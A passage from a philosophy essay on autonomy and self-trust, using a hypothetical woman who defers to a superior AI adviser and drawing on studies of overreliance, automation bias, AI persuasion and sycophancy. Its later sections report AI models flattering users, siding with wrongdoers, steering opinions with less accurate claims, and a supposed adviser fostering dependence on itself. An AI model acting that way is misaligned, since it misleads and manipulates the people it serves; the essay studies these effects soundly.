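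The comparison is limited because courts set the threshold low to protect people from interference. Mackenzie says that the autonomy citizens need for their legal rights is minimal and that personal autonomy requires much more. Nadia could pass the court's test and still have too little competence to justify trusting herself about her life's work. But Mackenzie credits Ms B with more than the minimum. Ms B was a Christian who found it hard to reconcile the decision with her faith. Mackenzie thinks Ms B showed trust in her own convictions and in the way she had examined them.

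A better objection is that standards rise when better methods appear. A doctor who diagnosed fractures by touch was competent before X-rays but would be negligent to work that way now. When Nadia has an excellent adviser at hand, relying on her own adequate judgment might be careless, especially if her mistakes would harm other people. This seems right, but it only gives her a reason to consult the adviser. She can do that and still trust her own judgment, just as a doctor who orders an X-ray still trusts herself to treat the fracture.

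According to *Epistemic Self-Trust*, people who trust themselves rely on their faculties, but they also care about their own need to know things and hold themselves to standards in meeting it. Nadia can meet that need by asking the adviser, provided she also notices when an answer makes no sense to her. If she is still right 70% of the time, her judgment is no worse than it was before she had an adviser.

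The threshold won't justify Nadia's self-trust on every subject. On some she may be worse than a coin toss, as Karen Jones's Peter is at recognizing sexism, and there she should distrust herself. *Self‐Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy* distinguishes self-trust in a particular role from more general kinds. Nadia could therefore stop trusting herself to forecast floods but still trust herself to run her own life. But she may not keep the two apart. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people who see an AI do well at a narrow task tend to credit it with much broader competence. They don't test this experimentally, and a superior adviser may deserve the credit. But Nadia could make the same hasty generalization about herself, and conclude from losing every argument about floods that she is a poor judge in general.

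### When skill declines

A person can also fall below a threshold she used to meet. Nadia ranked below her adviser from the start, but if she stopped forming her own judgments, her accuracy might also fall from 70% to 55%. Distrusting her own judgment was a mistake in the first year, but by the eighth it might be justified because relying on the adviser would have weakened it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from overdependence. Overreliance is trusting an AI beyond its abilities, as when someone accepts a wrong answer. Overdependence is a habit of using the AI in place of one's own judgment and learning. It is the greater danger with a superior adviser because a person can develop it without ever accepting a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people may lose both the skill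 and the motivation to solve problems themselves, and then become worse at telling how far to trust the AI.

They present this mostly as a risk. The strongest evidence they report comes from randomized experiments in which people who wrote with an AI produced less varied ideas and more similar phrasing, even when they later wrote without it. This resembles the case of the students whose comments on classmates' work got worse once the AI prompts stopped, though a narrower range of ideas is not quite the same as a lost skill.

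There is more evidence that people set their own judgment aside while an automated adviser is present. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Although cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of those pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. In a later study, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

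Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Someone who never looks may only be careless or busy, but someone who looks and still complies is discounting what she has seen, which Jovchevski and colleagues think interferes with her autonomy. Their conclusion depends on her trust being excessive. If an adviser is nearly always right, a person who sets aside her own reading of a gauge may be judging well. Neither study shows how anyone's confidence changed over the years. One of the people who donated their chat histories blamed self-doubt for the habit of asking AI for verdicts, but the doubt may have come before the habit.

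Not every lost skill matters for self-trust. Ibrahim and colleagues see little harm in losing speed at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about language models, partly because these are not yet reliable across everything people use them for. A superior adviser would largely remove that worry. But Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that reasoning and judgment support many other abilities, including the ability to evaluate information. Nadia can safely forget how to forecast a flood, but she still needs to be able to tell whether advice makes sense and whether she is enjoying herself.

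Disuse of judgment may be hardest to notice in the most important choices, like choosing a life's work, because people make them only a few times. They get their practice at knowing what they want from smaller choices, such as whom to ring on a Sunday evening. If Nadia left those to her adviser because they were trivial, she might have little practice to draw on when a larger choice came.

### The physician's wife

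A person can also lose trust in her judgment when it is perfectly good. Paul Benson describes a woman who is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, treats her temperament as an illness, hysteria. He sincerely believes this, and the medical establishment of the time agrees with him. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, by contrast, the husband tricks his wife into thinking that she is losing her mind. The physician's wife trusts her husband and the medical establishment, so she accepts the diagnosis for reasons that she respects. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and no longer feels worthy to act.

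Benson argues that the woman in this case can still reason well but lost her autonomy when she lost her sense of her own worth. The case is a problem for Christman's test because she knows how she came to have her attitude, and the explanation seems good to her.

Allen (2008), in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, replies that the misdiagnosed woman lacks the most important fact, that the diagnosis is false. If she knew this, she would reject its effect on her. Allen sees that this can't be the whole answer, because someone who carries an umbrella after a wrong forecast also acts on a falsehood but remains autonomous. He therefore distinguishes false information that a person reasons with from false information that stops her reasoning. The diagnosis stops the woman's reasoning because it damages her ability to evaluate herself, and without that ability she lacks the confidence to deliberate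 about anything important.

An accurate and kind adviser is uncomfortably similar to the physician. Nadia trusts it, it means well, and she has excellent reasons to believe what it tells her about herself. If she came to think her own judgment was worthless, she might look back at how that happened and find nothing to object to.

The obvious difference is that the adviser is right. An accurate adviser would have told the physician's wife that she was not ill, and might have told Anna that her grief made sense. It would also tell Nadia which questions she judges well, whereas the physician condemned a whole temperament.

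An accurate adviser can still do harm. Allen points out that constantly reminding a person of her real faults, as if she could never mend them, can damage her ability to evaluate herself. Suppose the adviser truthfully and gently tells Nadia each time she has misread a volunteer or overestimated her own patience. After some years she might stop relying on her own judgment of people altogether. Allen's remedy for the physician's wife was the truth, which Nadia already has. But she would lack a sense of proportion, since she could be good at reading people and still be worse at it than the adviser.

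Daventry, in *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons*, thinks Benson has misdescribed what people lose in such cases. Benson says that they no longer feel competent to answer for what they do. But the wife in the film accepts the blame for supposedly stealing her husband's watch, and victims often feel only too responsible. On Daventry's account, gaslighting makes a person falsely believe that she is not a source of reasons in some area of her life. It doesn't require malice. In one example, a senior colleague slaps a young academic, and a friend later tells her that women would do best to get used to such things. The friend is sincere and trying to help, but she contributes to the young woman's belief that her own discomfort doesn't matter.

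Daventry's account explains how even an accurate adviser could lead Nadia to a false belief. She may misjudge her own feelings, and the adviser may predict better than she can how long her enthusiasm for music will last. But her enthusiasm is still a reason to play. If years of accurate corrections led her to treat what she cares about as merely data for the adviser to interpret, she would be mistaken.

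### Claiming authority without being the better judge

In her 2008 paper, Mackenzie argues that a person's authority over her own life requires more than decisions that express who she is and what she values, because oppression may have shaped both. She must also regard herself as a legitimate source of that authority, an attitude Mackenzie later called self-authorization. This attitude requires self-respect, by which Mackenzie means seeing oneself as the moral equal of others.

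Ms B saw herself that way. Mackenzie contrasts her with Mrs H, whose case she bases on a real patient. Surgeons have amputated Mrs H's leg below the knee because of bone cancer, and her husband has left her because he is ashamed of her and thinks her disability too great a burden. Mrs H thinks she is nothing if she is not a wife. She tells her doctors that she wants to die and will refuse further treatment if the cancer spreads, though they think she has a fairly good chance of surviving for some years. Mackenzie thinks that simply granting a request made for those reasons and at that moment would not respect Mrs H's autonomy, and that her medical team should try to help her see her situation differently, without coercing her.

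Neither Ms B's authority nor Mrs H's lack of it depends on who predicts best. This suggests that Nadia can rank her judgment below the adviser's and still claim the authority to decide. People often do this in small matters. A woman may admit her sister has better taste and still choose her own sofa. Mackenzie describes a professor who is sure of her authority at work and comfortable letting her husband make all the family's financial decisions. Handing over a decision can even be a way of exercising authority. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* argues that authority over one's own choices must be something a person can share with others.

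The professor still relies on her own judgment in many matters, but Nadia's adviser has better judgment than Nadia on nearly every subject, including how to interpret her own feelings. Mackenzie thinks people need to trust their own interpretation when they work out which of their desires and commitments should count. If Nadia thought her judgment worse than the adviser's but still good enough, she could hear its interpretation and decide whether to accept it. If she thought her judgment worthless, she might still insist on her right to decide, but she would be like an heir who owns a company and signs whatever the manager puts in front of him. In variant B, where she refers every challenge back to the adviser, she may have stopped claiming even that right.

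So the two attitudes are compatible, but holding both for eight years takes some steadiness. They are a belief about accuracy, which the adviser's record confirms almost every day, and a sense of entitlement, which no record of correct predictions can confirm. Mackenzie thinks this sense of entitlement comes from other people.

### Could recognition from an AI count?

Mackenzie argues that a person can develop and keep these attitudes only in relationships where others recognize her. The two patients Mackenzie discusses show that recognition can both give a person a sense of having rights and lead others to act on her decisions. Mrs H had legal rights, but her marriage had not given her that sense. Ms B had a strong sense of her rights, but the hospital would not act on her decision until a court upheld it.

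An AI could probably help with what Mrs H lacked. An adviser that asked what she thought, waited for the answer and took it seriously might restore some of her confidence, just as Anna might have felt less incompetent if anyone had listened to her. The AI could have this causal effect even if it had no attitude towards her.

Praise needs more care. Allen describes a supervisor who gets an insecure worker to do a menial task by telling him that he is the only one in the department who can do it right. The worker may come to depend on such remarks and lose the ability to assess himself critically. A chatbot that praises everything its user thinks could have the same effect. But if the adviser tells Nadia that she was right about the old weir and that its own forecast was wrong, she has learned something about her competence, and it doesn't much matter that a machine told her.

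Unlike praise, respect does not have to be earned. Mackenzie speaks of *mutual* recognition, in which each person treats the other as a moral equal. The adviser's superior judgment does not prevent this, since a brilliant surgeon can recognize a patient as an equal. But an AI may not be able to recognize anyone. Susienka, who holds that an AI cannot give people the respect they are owed as persons, would say that Nadia's adviser only behaves as though it recognized her. Someone who thinks an AI could be a moral agent would have to leave the question open.

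Even if the adviser's recognition were genuine, it could not replace everyone else's. Mackenzie suggests that Mrs H might rebuild her sense of worth as a grandmother, as a friend or through her talent for sewing, and these depend on other people valuing her in those roles. Authority also depends on other people. Nadia's adviser could defer to her on every decision about the valley, but if the farmers and volunteers began taking their questions straight to the adviser, they would no longer be treating those decisions as hers.

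## What does it take to answer for one's own aims?

Suppose one of the farmers does bring a question to Nadia instead of to her adviser. His grandfather drained the lowest field on the farm, and he wants to know why it should become a marsh again. Nadia might give him good reasons or poor ones, or she might tell him to ask the adviser. Andrea Westlund argues that a person is autonomous only if she has answerability, a disposition to hold herself to responding when others fairly ask for her reasons.

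Westlund set out this account in *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003) and *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009). She wanted to distinguish governing one's own reasoning from being in its grip. Michael Bratman had argued that a person's settled policies speak for her because they tie her life together over time. But a policy can tie her life together even if it comes from depression or from obedience to somebody else. Westlund thinks an obedient person invites the response "That's so-and-so speaking, not you!", which Natalie Stoljar quotes in a symposium on the 2009 paper (Benson, Christman and colleagues, 2011).

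### Deep deference

*Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis* (Jackson, 2018) retells Westlund's example of the Deferential Wife, who talks to a friend about moving to Minneapolis for her husband's job. The wife says that the job is a great opportunity for him and that he has surely thought it through. In the end she can say only that she wants him to have what he wants. Westlund calls her deference deep because she has no reason for it that isn't itself deferential. By contrast, someone who always defers to her mother because her mother is wise and loves her has a reason of her own.

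Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, writes that the deeply deferential person hears challenges as addressed "through her to someone else". She may be able to examine an objection and construct a reply as well as anyone, but she doesn't expect herself to do so. When asked for reasons, she feels only pressure from outside, whereas an answerable person feels that she owes a response.

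A person can be answerable for her aims even if her defense of them fails. Westlund thinks answerability requires humility, in the sense of being open to finding that one cannot defend a commitment. Without it, a person could debate her critics without really listening to them.

Jackson thinks the wife's trouble starts earlier, because she doesn't see staying where she is as something she could choose. This may well be true of her, but as a general test of autonomy it would cast doubt on people whose autonomy nobody questions. Jackson himself notes that a kind man doesn't consider becoming a sadist. Westlund's test seems more sensible here, since the kind man can pass it without ever having considered cruelty, as long as he would take the question seriously if someone asked him why he was kind.

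### Two women who accept subordination

Answerability does not rule out any particular aims. Westlund's 2009 paper describes two fundamentalist women who accept a life of social and personal subordination. Only one of them is prepared to consider other people's criticisms and respond to them, even if they never convince her. Westlund counts only that woman as autonomous, although the two women's lives may look the same from a distance.

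The 2003 paper has a similar character, the Anti-Feminist, who thinks wives should put their own interests second and let their husbands make the decisions. *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (Lee 2022) explains why Westlund considers the Anti-Feminist autonomous. She can offer a justification, perhaps that she belongs to a religious community whose creed she shares, and other people can argue with her as a political or ethical opponent. They can't do this with the Deferential Wife, who offers no view of her own to oppose.

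But if the Anti-Feminist defers to her husband because the Bible requires it, she may only be deferring to scripture instead. According to Lee, Westlund answers that she must be willing to enter a potentially open-ended dialogue about herself. A friend could ask why she reads the passage that way, or why scripture should settle how she lives with her husband. If she accepts these questions as hers to answer, her deference isn't deep.

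Nadia doesn't owe an answer to everyone who wants one. Westlund discusses a patient called Betty, who refused skin-graft surgery that might have saved her life and rejected the demand that she give reasons. Westlund concludes that Betty was in the grip of independence and opposition to authority. This seems harsh, since a sick woman surrounded by articulate doctors may have good reason to say nothing. But Westlund also limits which challenges count. The critic must have some relationship to the person that makes sense of the challenge, and must allow for the kind of response the person is able to give. The person can reflect in private, and can respond by repairing or ending the practice in question instead of arguing about it. The farmer whose field will flood clearly has standing to ask Nadia for an answer, but she could probably ignore a stranger who just enjoys arguing about rivers.

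Nadia passes the test easily in variant A, where she gives her own reasons for the work. In variant B she refers every challenge back to the adviser, which is not always a failure. If the farmer asks how high the water will rise, sending him to the adviser is like sending him to a hydrologist. But if he asks why she thinks a marsh is worth more than his pasture, and she replies that the adviser has worked it out, she seems to be treating his question as one for her to pass on rather than answer.

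She might mean, however, that she has good reason to trust the adviser on this. The farmer could find out by asking why she follows its advice. If she refers that question to the adviser as well, her deference is deep. If she describes its record, and listens when he objects that being right about floods doesn't make it right about pastures, she is answering for her trust in the adviser, but she has not yet answered his question about the marsh.

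### Borrowed reasons

In a harder case, Nadia answers the farmer fluently. She says that the marsh will keep floodwater out of the village, that young salmon need slack water, and that the grazing was never worth much. The adviser supplied all of these reasons and perhaps the wording too.

It can't count against her that her reasons came from somewhere else. A doctor learned from her teachers why she should wash her hands, and the reasons are still hers. The problem, as Garnett warns, would be if the reasons she gives for staying in the valley are not what moves her. If she really stays because the adviser recommended it, she is rehearsing another's perspective without any critical engagement of her own, which is how Stoljar describes the deeply deferential person's response to challenges.

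An objection the adviser never foresaw might help to show whether Nadia is answering for her aim or only relaying the adviser's answers. The farmer could say that his grandfather dug those drains by hand, and that she talks about the valley as though nobody had ever made anything there. If Nadia can't reply until she has gone home and talked to the adviser, this doesn't show much, because answerability doesn't require quickness. What she does with the adviser's reply matters more. If she considers whether it really meets the farmer's complaint, and goes back to him even when she thinks it doesn't, she is holding herself to answering. If she only delivers it, she is a messenger. But a superior adviser will foresee most objections, so Nadia may seldom face this test, and the better the adviser prepares her, the less her fluency shows that she can answer for the aim herself.

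Nadia's response to losing one of her reasons would be more revealing. Suppose a survey finds that the river is now too warm for salmon. She may sensibly carry on for the sake of the village, but she ought to be somewhat less sure or change the plan. If she gets a new reason from the adviser whenever she loses an old one, and her confidence never changes, the reasons are probably not what motivates her.

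Whether Nadia's openness to giving up the aim is a sign that she answers for it depends on what would make her give it up, since a deeply deferential Nadia would also give up the valley if the adviser told her to. If the farmers and volunteers persuaded her to stop while the adviser still recommended going on, that would be strong evidence that she answers for the aim herself. Suppose instead that the adviser told her, with no explanation, to teach music. She should take this seriously, given how often the adviser is right. But if she were answering for the valley, she would want to know why, if only because the volunteers would ask her. If she switched to music without asking, she was probably not answering for the valley before.

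She might also answer the farmer by redrawing the plan so that the water stops at his fence. This is the kind of response Westlund means when she says answers need not be arguments, and it would be better evidence than a good speech.

Observers can also see deference where there is none. Garnett imagines a woman who seems to obey her conservative husband in everything, but chose him because his wishes matched the life she had already planned. If he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband. Nadia might likewise repeat the adviser's reasons word for word because they express what she had cared about all along.

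Evidence of this kind takes time to gather, and people often judge sooner. Lee discusses how they should do so, using the example of Jane, a contented housewife who resents being told that she has merely absorbed oppressive norms. Lee thinks that others should ask Jane for her reasons before they deny that she is autonomous, because the denial is disrespectful if it is wrong and outsiders easily make false assumptions. She cites research on women who campaign against abortion. Many described overcoming an initial reluctance about pregnancy, and some had earlier identified with liberal feminism, though an outsider might suppose that they had never questioned traditional roles.

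Lee recommends dialogue as a practice but does not define autonomy as answerability. Answerability can favor articulate people, and a fluent answer can hide the influence of oppression. The second worry is more serious when anyone can get articulate answers from an AI. A friend who wonders about Nadia should still ask her, but he will learn less from one good conversation than he would have learned about Jane.

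### A skill or a value?

John Christman suggests that Westlund has described a competence, the ability to examine properly one's reasons for having any values at all. Other people then matter only as far as they help with this examination, and even a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. If Westlund means more than this, Christman thinks she must be relying on an ideal of social relations that reasonable people disagree about.

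Westlund replies that the ability isn't enough, because a deeply deferential person may have it. This seems right. Nadia might defend the valley brilliantly in a debating contest and still feel that the farmer's question had nothing to do with her, and more practice at reasoning wouldn't change that.

Westlund's reply about the ideal is less complete. She points out that a person can be answerable without valuing answerability or thinking that everyone should live that way. She also says that if self-government has this relational structure, the structure doesn't come from a particular vision of the good life. But Christman partly questions whether self-government has that structure, and Westlund says she is still grappling with the objection.

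Paul Benson argues that the account is not purely formal, because it involves some commitment to particular values. Holding oneself answerable means applying a standard to oneself, and people disagree about who may demand an answer from whom. He also thinks that nobody can hold themselves answerable without the sense of competence and worth that his own account requires.

Westlund replies to the first point that the standard is itself open to argument, and that other formal theories are in the same position. Philosophers who make reflective endorsement the test of autonomy don't require people to endorse that test. On the second point, she accepts that severe self-doubt could undermine answerability, but argues that it would also undermine autonomy on almost any other account. She therefore doubts that there is a strong distinction between formal and weakly substantive views. She still doesn't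 require a separate attitude of self-worth, because she regards answerability as itself a form of self-respect.

Whether the view counts as formal seems to matter little. Benson's point about confidence matters more for Nadia, since eight years with an adviser whose judgment is better than hers could leave her feeling unqualified to answer anyone. Westlund adds that too much confidence can do similar damage. If the adviser gave Nadia a reply to every objection, she might become so sure about the valley that no critic could make her reconsider.

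James Rocha gives an extreme example of someone with an answer to everything. In a sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle, Clayton Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who has written many books defending his views and doesn't know that he is Black. Rocha thinks Westlund must call Bigsby autonomous even after he learns his race, because he can still defend his values. Westlund disagrees, arguing that Bigsby is in the grip of his values, despite his books, because he can't entertain the possibility that he is wrong.

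Rocha's main objection is that the account misses how oppression warps people's values from outside until those values undermine their self-respect. He finds it strange to say that such people are in control of their lives. Westlund replies that oppression may destroy answerability more often than we would like to think. When it does not, the person can review the values oppression gave her, so those values no longer control her, even if the process harmed her in other ways.

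That reply depends on how well she can review them. Nadia might judge the farmer's complaint by her adviser's standard that a worthwhile project should outlast her. Answering to other people helps more than private reflection here, because the farmer has his own standards and might tell her that a pasture can be worth making even if it doesn't last.

### When nobody asks

Stoljar raises a different problem, which is that a disposition to answer shows itself only if someone asks, and people who live under oppression may rarely hear its norms challenged. Admiration might have the same effect for Nadia, who could go eight years without having to justify the restoration if everyone loved it.

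Westlund accepts that a person whom nobody has challenged can be autonomous, because she is open to rethinking her values in a way that someone without the disposition to answer for them is not. Westlund says most of us have some deeply held values that nobody has ever questioned. This is a fair reply, but Stoljar also asks how anyone would develop the disposition without education, open debate and exposure to other perspectives. People may need some of the same things to keep it. If nobody has asked Nadia for a reason in eight years, neither she nor anyone else has much evidence that she would still feel she owed one.

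In a later chapter, *Answerability*, Stoljar argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy. Westlund's approach responds to the dilemma that constraining circumstances seem to undermine people's autonomy, but saying so seems to erase their agency and disrespect what they value. Stoljar thinks this dilemma rests on a mistake, because a person can lack autonomy and still be a responsible agent with her own perspective.

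Variant C supports her distinction. The company that runs the adviser can change its advice at will, but Nadia answers the farmer exactly as she does in A, so if the company's power makes her less autonomous, her answers will not show it. The farmer could also fairly hold her responsible for flooding his field.

Westlund could accept this. She calls answerability a necessary part of autonomy and stays neutral on whether it is sufficient, as Pisani (2024) points out in *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy*. Pisani mainly objects to treating answerability as the only test. A person who is generally open to criticism can still sometimes give in to pressure. Nadia might agree late one evening to take on the estuary as well, just to end the conversation. Pisani also objects to Westlund's view that a person can answer to critics she imagines. He thinks this is valuable reflection but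 not dialogue, because imagined critics, unlike real ones, are not free to say what they like.

He also complains that answerability is reactive, whereas self-government involves taking the lead. He would put more weight on claiming the authority to speak for oneself, which people can do before anyone has criticized them. Someone who tells his friends that he is gay takes ownership of that identity without having to defend it. Other people can intrude on this authority, for example by asking a person a question and then answering it for her.

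An adviser that knew Nadia very well could easily fall into the habit of proposing each new aim before she had said what she wanted. She might then defend every one of them conscientiously, and so satisfy Westlund's condition, without ever having spoken first. Pisani's addition therefore seems worth having, at least for people whose advisers can guess what they are about to say.

### Answering for the policy of deferring

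Suppose now that Nadia defers to the adviser about everything, and that when people challenge one of her aims she defends the policy of deferring. She says that the adviser is right far more often than she is and that her life has gone better since she began to follow it. She resembles the Anti-Feminist in both her deference and her defense of it, and Westlund would presumably count her as autonomous in holding the policy. In the terms of *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, perhaps she has shared her authority with the adviser by exercising a normative power, which is a power, like the power to promise, to change what people owe or may do.

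Garnett would not be satisfied with this. He thinks that failing to justify oneself is often a sign of deference, but that some people see clearly that they are deferring, could say so if asked, and are still under another's rule. His objection would apply to Nadia only if she had begun to treat the adviser's recommendations as orders. The dissertation *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife* comes closer to her case. It accepts Westlund's explanation of why the wife isn't autonomous, but argues that anyone who cares about autonomy should also be concerned when the Anti-Feminist autonomously commits herself to deferring.

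Nadia also can't fully answer the farmer by defending her policy. The adviser's record gives her a reason to believe that restoring the valley is a good idea, but it doesn't explain why a marsh is worth the loss of his field. Westlund asks people to answer for the commitments that guide what they do, and restoring the valley is one of Nadia's. She could therefore be autonomous about her policy but not about the aim that takes up most of her time.

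Nadia also can't defer to the adviser about everything and still answer for doing so. Suppose her sister objects to the policy, saying that the adviser never suggests anything that would leave Nadia less time to talk to it. If Nadia asks the adviser whether this is true and accepts whatever it says, she has stopped answering for the policy too. She may ask it for evidence, but she has to judge the objection herself, and for that she needs some view of her own about how her life is going and what would count as its going well. So if she answers for her policy, she defers less than she says. Her reasons for adopting the policy eight years ago won't be enough, because her sister is asking why she keeps to it now.

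## Can a superior AI be the one a person answers to?

Nadia's adviser could challenge her too, probably better than her sister or the farmer could. It has a record of what she said about the marsh three years ago, and it can tell which of her reasons are weakest. But it isn't clear that anyone can owe an answer to an AI, or what Nadia's answers would be worth if she lost every argument. So even if autonomy requires a disposition to answer when others fairly ask, an adviser that asked every day might not be ideal.

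### Who may demand an answer

Stephen Darwall distinguishes demanding something of a person from informing him of something. A review of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes one of his examples, in which a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. If the sergeant told the private that Patton commanded the Third Army, he would be giving him something to believe. The order gives the private a reason to act that rests on the sergeant's authority, not on any good the push-ups would do. A private who ignores a valid order wrongs the sergeant, who can hold him to account. An order to a private in an opposing army gives him no such reason.

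Darwall thinks anyone who makes such a demand presupposes a kind of equality. The sergeant must assume that the private can see the order as legitimate and demand the push-ups of himself. Despite their ranks, the sergeant treats the private as his equal in basic authority and competence. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, Korsgaard (2007) notes that Darwall applies this to every attempt to give a reason of this kind, not only to moral demands. So it should apply to the farmer who asks why his field must become a marsh. Nadia could fairly demand answers from him in turn about what his cattle do to the river.

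Superior judgment does not give the adviser the standing to hold a person to account. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall argues against Raz that the benefit of following someone is the wrong kind of reason to think they have authority. By the same reasoning, Nadia doesn't owe the adviser a reply just because its question is shrewd.

For the adviser to have standing, people would also have to be able to hold it to account. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says that an agent is accountable to people who can ask it for information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Nadia can ask the adviser why it suggested the valley and argue with its reply. Sanctioning it is harder, because if she stopped using it, the company would lose a customer but the adviser might not be affected.

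Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models cannot commit themselves to claims, however capable they are, because commitment requires a position among others who can challenge the claim and impose consequences, and models have no such position. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) adds that a model may defend keeping promises in one context and breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. This objection is weaker against an adviser that keeps track of eight years of its own advice and corrects contradictions when Nadia finds them.

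Other philosophers are more willing to hold AI to account. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without feelings could have what John Rawls called the first moral power, which is roughly the ability to understand, apply and act from principles of justice. One objection is that nobody could tell whether such an AI acted *from* the principles or merely in line with them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) avoids questions about inner life. In its example, a will appoints an AI as executor, with authority to settle disputes between the heirs. The AI can be held accountable for how well it does this job regardless of whether it can suffer. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares AI systems with corporations, which are also nonhuman agents that pursue goals and raise questions about who is responsible.

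The example of the executor suggests how an AI might acquire standing, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could provide it. Nadia's own adviser holds no office that would give it standing, but suppose the villagers appointed another AI to look after their interests in the river, authorized it to question her, and could dismiss it if it did the job badly. She would then owe it answers, much as she would owe them to a human official, although it would be asking on the villagers' behalf.

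### Does the questioner need standing?

Westlund gives some support to both answers. She compares answerability to Darwall's "second-personal" competence and describes the autonomous person as one responsible self among many. This suggests that Nadia must see herself as owing answers to people who could also owe answers to her. But Westlund's condition for autonomy is the disposition to answer, which a person can exercise in response to a question even if nobody is entitled to a reply. Since Westlund allows that a person can answer to imagined critics, she could hardly object to an artificial one. She also writes of being responsive to "external critical perspectives", which an AI, like a novel, can surely supply.

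The adviser can therefore help Nadia without having any standing of its own. It could raise the farmer's complaint about his grandfather's drains before he does, but she would still owe the answer to him. If she satisfied the adviser and then considered the matter closed, she would have practised her reasoning but neglected the person entitled to hear it.

McQueen (2019), in *Recognition and social freedom*, holds that a person is free if others recognize her as a "discursive equal", able to argue with them about whether her reasons for acting are good. On this view, even excellent objections from the adviser would not be enough for Nadia if it could not recognize her as an equal.

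### Losing every argument

The best evidence that AI can out-argue people comes from politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 language models were instructed to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved them by about 12 points relative to a control group. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points more than just telling it to be persuasive, but the methods that most increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

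In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Each participant discussed a policy by text with an AI or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for a £1,000 prize. The shifts below are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something nonpolitical.

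| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and listeners were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false.

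AI could also persuade people to act. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

These were short conversations with strangers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, and Nadia knows more about her own life than most people know about policy. But she talks to her adviser every day, so its influence would have little time to fade.

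Losing an argument isn't bad for autonomy in itself, since answerability doesn't require a successful defense. But it is bad if Nadia would have lost whichever side the adviser took. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one model can move people in opposite directions. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and had most of them discuss it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. They instructed the model to hold one position, the other or neither, but never to persuade. People moved towards whichever position it held, though further when it favored feminism. Those who talked to the version with no assigned position also moved towards the pro-feminist position.

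If Nadia's adviser could argue as effectively for teaching music as for restoring the valley, her openness to criticism would make her easier to steer. She would listen, find no good reply, and change her mind, so her aims would depend on which objections the adviser chose to raise. A deeply deferential woman has to hear a recommendation before she follows it, but an answerable one might reach the same aim after what felt like a searching debate. Honesty would help, because the adviser would raise only objections it had good grounds for. But where several aims are equally good, there will be well-grounded objections to all of them.

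### Never having to argue

A flattering adviser fails Nadia in the opposite way, by giving her nothing to answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behavior. The models affirmed users' past or proposed actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of the posts on average.

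The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a nonsycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no detectable difference. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its answers higher.

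In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the nonsycophantic reply sided with the forum against the user, so the difference between the groups combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. It is therefore harder to tell how much damage flattery does by itself, but that matters less here because a flattered person misses the criticism. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. If Nadia's adviser did this, she could talk about the marsh all evening without hearing about the farmer.

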